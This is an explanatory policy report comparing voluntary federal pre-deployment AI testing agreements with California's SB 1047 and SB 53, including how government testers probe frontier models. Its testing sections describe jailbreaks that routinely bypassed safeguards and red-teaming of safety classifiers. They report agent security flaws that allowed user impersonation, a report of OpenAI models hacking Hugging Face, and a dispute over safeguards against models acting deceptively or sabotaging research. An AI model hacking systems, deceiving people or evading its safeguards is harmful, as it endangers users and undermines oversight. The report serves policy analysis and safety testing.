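# Voluntary federal testing agreements and SB 1047's mandatory safety duties for frontier AI developers

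## The 2024 agreements and the California bill

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Training one takes so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it. Governments worry about what these models might help people do, such as build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and about what the models might do themselves with little human supervision.

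Two American responses to that worry arrived almost together in the last days of August 2024. In the first, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, voluntarily agreed to give the federal US AI Safety Institute access to their new models. The Biden administration had set up the institute, a small testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The second was SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed binding safety duties on anyone who trained a large enough model.

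The California Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The state Senate approved it on 29 August, the day the institute announced its agreements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. Although SB 1047 never took effect, its final text is detailed enough to compare, step by step, with what the federal testers were getting. A company that faced both would have wanted to know whether it could do the safety work once or would have to do it twice, perhaps in incompatible ways.

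### The federal memoranda

Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding with the institute, a written record of how the two parties intend to work together. Such a memorandum usually creates no obligation that a court would enforce. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these two as "non-legally binding". That is very likely right, but the label alone doesn't prove it, because parties sometimes include a binding clause, such as one on confidentiality, in an otherwise non-binding memorandum.

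The main public account of the terms is NIST's one-page announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. According to NIST, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company before and after public release. They also allow joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. NIST added that the institute "plans to provide feedback" to the companies on possible safety improvements, working closely with its UK counterpart. This last item reads as a statement of the institute's intentions and may not be a term of the memoranda.

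FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* compared the memoranda with the Biden administration's earlier voluntary safety commitments, to which 16 companies had agreed, and judged that the new agreements went deeper because they let the government review the models themselves. The UK institute had already tested one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release in June 2024 and had shared the results with the US institute under an arrangement between the two bodies. The memoranda gave the US institute direct access to the models.

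A good deal is missing from the announcement:

- what makes a new model "major", and who decides
- how long before release the institute gets access
- whether testers receive the model's weights (the trained numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) or only query it through an interface
- whether a company must wait for the results, or act on them, before it releases
- who may publish the findings
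- how either side can end the arrangement.

Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda, so any claim about their terms, including those made here, currently rests on NIST's announcement, the companies' statements and press reports. In May 2026 a government spokesperson described the two partnerships as "ongoing" but reflecting "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The 2024 terms may therefore differ from what the companies do now.

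Varghese noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, a Reuters report of the same day, that a California vote was imminent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and wrote that "we think it's important that this happens at the national level", a remark that SC Magazine quoted in full. Altman did not name the bill, but Jackson took the remark as a dig at it. OpenAI, Meta and Google had written to California lawmakers with concerns about SB 1047. Nothing public shows that the bill prompted the agreements, or that either side rushed them to influence the vote.

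### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill's full text, by contrast, is available. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) runs to 26 pages in its final, enrolled version, and most of its effects would have depended on three definitions.

Under SB 1047, until the end of 2026, a model would have been a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million. The cost would have been based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so a company that trained on its own cheaper hardware could not have avoided coverage by citing what it actually spent. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the operations threshold by regulation, while the $100 million threshold would have stayed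 in the statute and risen with inflation.

Fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model by exposing it to more data, could also create a covered model if the developer started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Lighter modifications produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

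The bill defined a "developer" as anyone who performed the initial training of a covered model, or did enough fine-tuning to create a new one. The definition covered individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, but not government agencies that trained their own models. It did not depend on the developer's revenue or where its offices were.

"Critical harm" is the definition that did most to set the bill's ambitions. Lawmakers listed four kinds:

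1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
3. the same scale of loss from a model that acted with limited human oversight, where the conduct would have been a serious enough crime had a human committed it
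4. other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

In every case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a larger software system to which the model had made no material contribution. Because of these exceptions, developers would have had to assess whether a model adds anything to the risk, which is much harder to test than whether it can explain something dangerous. The bill does not define "mass casualties" or "materially enable", so developers would have had to interpret both terms themselves, at least until the state issued guidance or a court ruled.

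The duties on developers fall into four groups, in roughly the order in which a model's life would trigger them:

1. Before training began, the developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy, alongside cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down promptly.
2. Before release, or any use beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records that would let others replicate the tests, add safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.
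3. Within 30 days of first release and every year afterwards, a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance for the California Attorney General, and from 2026 an independent auditor had to check compliance annually.
4. Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the developer had to report it to the Attorney General.

SB 1047 also included whistleblower protections, a requirement that operators of large computing clusters check their customers, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a plan for a public computing cluster. NIST announced no equivalent provisions in its agreements.

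### An example model

Suppose that Newsom had signed the bill and that a company plans to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a market cost of $150 million. Training starts before 2027, and the company has a memorandum with the institute like those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The planned training run would use twice the threshold number of operations and cost one and a half times the threshold amount, so the model is a covered model. The inflation adjustment, which was to begin in 2026, would not change that, because prices would have to rise by 50 percent before a $150 million run no longer met the cost threshold.

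Both conditions affect which models are covered, however. At $150 million for 2 × 10^26 operations, the price is $0.75 per billion billion operations. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at that price would cost $90 million, so the bill would not cover it even though it passes the operations threshold. If cloud prices fell by more than a third before training started, the original run would also cost less than $100 million and be exempt. Because the legislature tied coverage to money as well as scale, improvements in hardware would have exempted larger training runs over time without any amendment to the bill.

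The same price shows what happens when somebody else fine-tunes the example model:

| Operations used in fine-tuning | Cost at the same price | Status under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | $7.5 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model, on a literal reading |
| 2 × 10^25 | $15 million | A covered model derivative, which several of the original developer's duties would reach |
| 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | A new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer |

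The first row looks like a drafting oddity. The legislature counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for less seems to fall into neither category unless someone then builds it into other software. Cheap fine-tuning can still strip out a model's safeguards, but the original developer would have had to consider that possibility, because its protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modification.

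It is harder to say whether the memorandum covers the example model. The model would surely be "major" in any ordinary sense, but NIST gave no threshold. The institute might be very interested in a small model with alarming skills in biology, even if training it took far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a company might decide that a large but unremarkable model is not major enough to hand over.

### Reach and force

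In August 2024 the memoranda covered two companies, both of which had chosen to sign. SB 1047 would have covered every developer above the thresholds, including those that did not want government testing. The example company falls under both, so this difference does not affect it. But a competitor that trains the same model without a memorandum would have to meet every California requirement listed above, even though it would have no duty to give the federal government access.

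Under the memoranda, government staff examine the model. SB 1047 would have required the developer to test its own model and held it responsible for the quality of the testing. The Attorney General would have received documents, but no provision required the developer to give the model to a state laboratory.

No public source gives the withdrawal terms of the memoranda. If they are non-binding, as Jackson reported, a company could stop cooperating at will and face no consequences beyond embarrassment and the government's displeasure. That is an inference, but it fits the later record. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, found that nobody at the frontier companies was legally obliged to listen to the institute, by then renamed CAISI, and that no statute set out its role in the voluntary agreements.

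Developers could not have opted out of SB 1047. The Attorney General could have sued for a court order, damages and a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For the example model, those limits come to $15 million and $45 million. The civil penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so filing a form late would not by itself have led to one. The bill would also have voided any contract term meant to waive or shift the liability.

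The penalty looks small compared with a leading AI company's revenue. A court order against a release was probably the more serious threat, and the memoranda have no known equivalent.

### What came after

Both instruments had successors, and the later record is the best evidence on how voluntary testing and state duties fit together in practice.

- September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the 29th.
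- June 2025: The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As Axios reported, people expected it to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, but it kept testing models.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower law that relies more on disclosure.
- January 2026: SB 53 took effect.
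- May 2026: CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements and confirmed that it had renegotiated the earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
- June 2026: President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for federal testing, up to 30 days before they planned to release them to other partners, as described in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.
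- August 2026: The White House finalized a voluntary framework for that testing and did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework on 1 September, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explained, and nine days later the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

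## Writing a safety protocol before training

Section 22603(a) of SB 1047 would have required the example company to do eight things "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The later tests and audits would have relied on the safety protocol that the company wrote at this stage.

### Section 22603(a) in order

Before training began, the developer first had to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical security protections against unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe modification after training. These had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as state-backed hacking groups. Requiring the protections before training makes sense, because a thief can copy a model's weights at any point once training has begun.

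The bill next required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training run, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. A company that had published its weights would not have had to disable copies held by others. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Section 22603(a) left the decision to shut down to the developer and gave no state official the power to order it.

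The third duty, and the longest, was the written safety and security protocol. In it the developer had to:

- set out protections that, if they worked, would amount to reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check them
- identify a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, and explain how the tests dealt with later modifications
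- explain how it would meet its other duties and put its safeguards in place
- describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown
- describe how it could change the protocol.

The first item would have required the plan itself to be good enough, so a company could not have complied just by writing down what it already meant to do.

The company then had to follow the protocol as written and designate senior personnel to answer for compliance by employees and contractors. It had to keep an unredacted copy, with dated records of revisions, for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. Once a year it had to review the protocol against changes in the model's capabilities and in industry practice. (Nobody can finish an annual review before training starts, so presumably the company only needed the arrangements in place by then.)

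The company would also have had to publish a copy of the protocol, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General would have received the redacted copy automatically and the full text on request, and the state's public records law would not have applied to either. The company would have had 30 days after a material change to publish an updated version.

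The eighth duty was a catch-all that required developers to use reasonable care to take "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. A developer that fully followed a detailed protocol could still have broken the law by ignoring a danger the protocol left out.

### What an outsider could check

Under the bill, a third party had to be able to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its protocol. No court ever interpreted that phrase, so any example of what would pass is a reading of the text. Suppose that the example company writes this:

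> We will assess the model for dangerous biological capabilities at appropriate points during training and may consider pausing if the results are concerning.

Almost any conduct fits that sentence. The company could run one test or twenty, it alone decides what is concerning, and it can keep the promise about pausing merely by thinking about it. The following version would probably pass:

> We will run the biology test in Appendix B when training reaches 2.5 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25, 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations. If the model answers more than 60 percent of the questions correctly, the head of safety will stop training within 24 hours. Training will resume only after the head of safety has signed a written risk assessment.

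An auditor who knows no biology can ask for four dated results, compare each with 60 percent, and look for the stop time and the signature. Numbers help but aren't essential. "Three outside biologists will vote, and training will stop if two object" is just as easy to check, although it relies on expert judgment. If 60 percent is far too lenient, the second version fails the requirement of reasonable care even though it passes the test of objectivity.

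Wording like the first version's is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the published frameworks it examined use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development.

### What the federal agreements left to promises

The federal agreements, as NIST announced them, contain no equivalent of these duties. They begin with access to a major new model, and by then the company has usually finished most of the training. The announcement mentions no written plan, security standard, shutdown capability or responsible officer. The joint research on reducing risks could have helped a company write a better protocol, but it would not have required the company to write one. The agreements could include an unpublished term about training, though NIST would have had little reason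 to leave it out of the announcement.

The federal testing agreements and SB 1047 would have overlapped on one point, external access to the model. SB 1047 defined the protocol as one the developer must comply with to train, operate or possess the model, or to "provide external access" to it. Giving federal testers an unreleased model is external access, so the example company's federal testing would have had to comply with its state protocol.

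Otherwise, companies had made only voluntary promises about this stage. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting model weights and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. None of the eight was to write a plan before training.

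The commitments from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 came closer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their main terms. Signatories promised to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training", to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That last promise is about as strong on paper as anything in SB 1047, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the commitments.

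The Seoul signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, but only twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. The other eight had not, even though publishing a document is about the easiest promise to keep and to check.

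### How well companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on the White House commitments. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

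The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple came last with 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because of their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the commitment closest to SB 1047's first duty, and eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The individual scores support the lower number, because three companies met two of the three indicators and the remaining two can have met at most one each, for a total of at most 8 points out of 48.

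These scores measure public evidence, and a company may do more than it discloses. This matters most for security, because describing defences in public can help an attacker. SB 1047 partly dealt with this by giving the Attorney General the right to read the unredacted protocol. The scoring also required considerable judgment. The two researchers initially agreed on 76 percent of items, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce agreement about half the time. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, a defect that SB 1047 addressed by demanding objective requirements.

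Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much the companies' own frameworks commit them to. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. That standard is demanding for a young industry, but a framework combining the best practices already found across the twelve would have scored 54 percent. The median score was zero for having a dedicated risk executive, which was roughly the aim of SB 1047's provision on senior personnel.

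Neither study can show whether a company follows its framework internally. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) states that this often remains unclear and notes that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews.

### When a company rewrites its plan

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored best of the twelve frameworks, so it is a fair test of how firm a voluntary plan is. In 2026 the company replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described the new version as a "walk-back on pause commitments" and urged Anthropic to reverse it. The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not do the same.

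In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and checked whether the company's own account of the revision would have told a reader what had changed. Anthropic made 86 material changes in Version 3.0. It weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Its account omitted 27 of these changes and mentioned another 31 only in general terms. For example, it did not mention dropping a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

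Anthropic did explain at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, so it did not hide the main change. It is also the only company that publishes marked-up comparisons between versions of its commitments, although it did not publish one for this revision.

The pattern extends beyond Anthropic. For the eight revisions that developers published with some account of the changes, Zhu found that readers could not identify 64 percent of material changes from that account, or 30 percent if a general hint counts. Across all twelve revisions he traced, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Language models did much of the work of classifying changes, and no second person classified them independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The overall direction held when other models repeated a sample of the work.

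Under SB 1047, a company could have revised its plan, but the new version would still have had to amount to reasonable care, and the Attorney General could have compared the full texts of both versions. A voluntary framework has no such minimum, so the company that wrote it can weaken it at any time, and the main consequence is criticism.

### Detail against room to change

Some of those revisions may have been improvements. Tests become obsolete, and a company that learns its biology test is useless should drop it. This is the main argument for keeping safety plans general. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which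 acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed. It proposes letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims.

The objection about speed is strongest against a statute that itself lists the tests. It is weaker against SB 1047, which left the detail to a document that the company wrote and could revise whenever the science changed.

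A harder problem is that enforcing detailed promises can lead companies to promise less. A company that can be sued for missing a 24-hour deadline has good reason to promise seven days instead, or to mention no deadline at all. The bill addressed this by requiring reasonable care, which a thin plan would not have met. But nobody knew quite what reasonable care required of a frontier developer, so even a company with a precise plan could have been unsure whether it had promised enough.

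Defenders of flexible commitments also reply that public promises are enforceable without a dedicated law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes this case for the voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that, under the accord, companies should have internal controls that monitor models during training as well as deployment.

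In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a negotiator who drafted binding security agreements with companies for the US government argues that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. "Will" and "shall" are better. Whether the commission can enforce a commitment therefore depends on specific wording, which flexible commitments tend to avoid.

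On balance, the case for detail seems stronger, as long as companies can revise the protocol easily and visibly. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change along with its direction. Neither SB 1047 nor its successor required such a list.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 made the voluntary framework a legal duty. It applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, among them risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The text in AGORA's *California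 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, bears that out:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before training each covered model | No deadline before training; one framework for all frontier models |
| Quality of the plan | Must amount to reasonable care | Must describe the company's approach |
| Checkable wording | Required | Not required |
| Full shutdown | Capability and conditions for use | Nothing |
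| Responsibility | Designated senior personnel | A description of internal governance |
| Review | Every year | Every year |
| Material changes | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days, with a justification |
| Unredacted text | Attorney General may see it on request | Company keeps redacted material for five years; no express right of access |

If the example company had $400 million in revenue last year, SB 53 doesn't require a framework from it, even for a $150 million training run. If its revenue was above the law's threshold and it has trained frontier models before, it should already have a framework when the new run begins. The missing deadline matters most for a high-revenue company training its first frontier model, because it becomes a frontier developer only when training starts.

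The duty to comply with the framework is still a real change from the voluntary system. The first public dispute over it arose in February 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently over long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It denied any violation but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

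That ambiguity helps the company under SB 53, because a vague promise is harder to break. The same concession would have been awkward under SB 1047, under which a plan had to set requirements that an outsider could readily check. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

How the dispute arose also fits a prediction in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

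Reviews of the frameworks since SB 53 took effect are mostly unflattering. In July 2026 a panel of seven experts at the Future of Life Institute, using public evidence and survey answers, gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The institute said the frameworks were fuller but had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, so its standards are high. Zhu found no sign that the new duty to justify changes had made revisions more transparent. Before the law took effect, 60 percent of material changes were not identifiable, compared with 67 percent afterwards, but three revisions before and five after are too few for the difference to prove much.

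Some companies now keep more than one safety document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and a Responsible Scaling Policy that it treats as voluntary. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes it as designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Keeping separate documents is a reasonable way to manage legal risk, but it also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in the one it can most easily abandon.

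By late 2026 the debate had returned to measures that SB 53 left out. OpenAI had lobbied against the law in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The request came a month after OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

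On 18 November Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, published recommendations that went further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during and after training. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

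## Giving federal testers access to an unreleased model

Once the example company has trained its model, it can offer the model to federal testers under its memorandum. Neither the government nor the developers have published a testing procedure, but reports on past tests and the companies' own accounts give enough detail to reconstruct one.

### From the offer to the findings

A test runs roughly as follows:

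1. The company offers the government a new model.
2. The two sides settle which version the testers get, for how long, and which safeguards the company will switch off.
3. Government staff test the model in separate risk areas, such as biology and hacking.
4. The testers send the company their findings, ideally before release.
5. The company decides whether to fix anything and when to release.

What testers can learn depends heavily on which version of the model they get. If they ask a fully protected model how to grow a dangerous virus, it will probably refuse, and they won't find out whether it could have answered. They can find out by using a version without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only", but they also need the protected version to test whether the public model's safeguards hold. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

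The companies have sometimes given testers more than access to a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers developed attacks on the weakest version and refined them against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them its safeguard designs, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, which screen for attempts to misuse the model.

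OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for the UK institute. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so a successful attack by the testers doesn't mean that an ordinary criminal could repeat it. But the advantages let testers find more flaws in the time they have. Neither company mentioned handing over model weights.

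Testers mainly ask the model questions with known answers, set it practical tasks, have an expert watch it work, and try to defeat its safeguards. For a practical task, their software sends the model a description of the goal and the available tools, along with a record of the steps so far. The model proposes a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and adds the output to the next prompt. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches the step limit.

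Small faults in such a setup can make a model look weaker than it is. So when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they started with a practice set of tasks, looked for problems by hand and adjusted their prompts before running the full set. In their technical report, they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model "is safe or appropriate for release". That disclaimer also limits what a company could prove to California with such a report.

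### The first two published tests

The US and UK institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet together before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They did the same with o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, but the reports on these tests are still useful for understanding the procedure.

For Sonnet the institutes covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. They compared it with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1 they dropped the safeguard tests and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the US institute with o1. The main numbers come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of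 Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% (46% in the technical report) | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
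| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are small. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. By the institutes' method, a score like Sonnet's has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of one challenge is little evidence that either model is better. More interestingly, o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. Across individual attempts, o1 succeeded 35 percent of the time and the best comparison model 30 percent.

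The US institute tested the models on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet scored well below human experts in most categories, but with access to bioinformatics tools it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also improved o1's results. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

The US testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and most of them worked. The UK testers also used private jailbreaks and found that they could "routinely" get past the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found other AI systems vulnerable in the same way, and that a developer may have further protections against misuse. It did not report whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

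NIST's summary and the full technical report give different scores for o1 on the UK's apprentice-level hacking tasks. The summary gives o1 36 percent, well behind the best comparison model, while the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives both models 46 percent. Sonnet had scored 36 percent on those tasks a month earlier, so the lower number may be a copying error. NIST left the 36 percent figure unchanged when it updated the page in February 2025.

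Scores also seem to shift between rounds of testing. In November the upgraded Sonnet scored 57 percent at improving machine-learning models. In December the best of the models compared with o1 scored 49 percent on what looks like the same test. Unless the testers left Sonnet out, its score fell by at least 8 points. The testers changed some of their software between the two rounds to suit o1, which might explain the drop.

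The institutes acknowledged other weaknesses in their tests. They had only "a limited period" with each model and did not say how many days. OpenAI gave them an early version of o1 that lacked some of the final safeguards and had trouble using tools, which the testers could only partly work around. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and ordinary users would have much longer to find better techniques.

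Nearly all of these limits push scores down, so a high score is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. A company deciding whether to release a model should therefore be most skeptical of low scores.

### What testers found in 2025

The next year's work shifted from measuring models towards attacking their defences, and produced clearer results. In July 2025 CAISI, the renamed US institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. It found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

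CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but used it mainly to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. The flaws it found had therefore probably reached users. This is an argument for access after release, the part of the agreements that gets less attention.

The UK institute worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. It met with OpenAI staff about once a week and sent them more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws in its software, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

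Both governments' testers also examined several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses, which Anthropic patched or used to improve its detection. One attack worked so broadly that fixing a single weakness would have left similar ones open, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards. The testers and Anthropic were in contact every day during critical periods.

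The companies published these accounts on the same day, and each had an interest in presenting the work as a success. They didn't list any flaws they had failed to fix. But the accounts are specific, and the testers endorsed them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' posts for the "concrete security improvements" that had followed. The UK institute, now the AI Security Institute, also welcomed the posts and said its work was meant to teach governments about AI's risks and help developers improve their security.

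The companies gave the testers internal documents and lists of known weaknesses, and worked with them for months. This cooperation is probably the best evidence for voluntary testing. A company might have been much more guarded with a regulator that could use the same documents to block a release or seek a penalty. But both companies had chosen to take part, so their experience doesn't show how voluntary testing would work with a reluctant company.

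### The agreements of May 2026

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST gave the total when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It didn't break the total down, and the agreements also allow testing after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests could be much lower.

The renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI follow directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but their terms are unpublished too. NIST disclosed that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where staff can presumably use questions and threat information they can't make public. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

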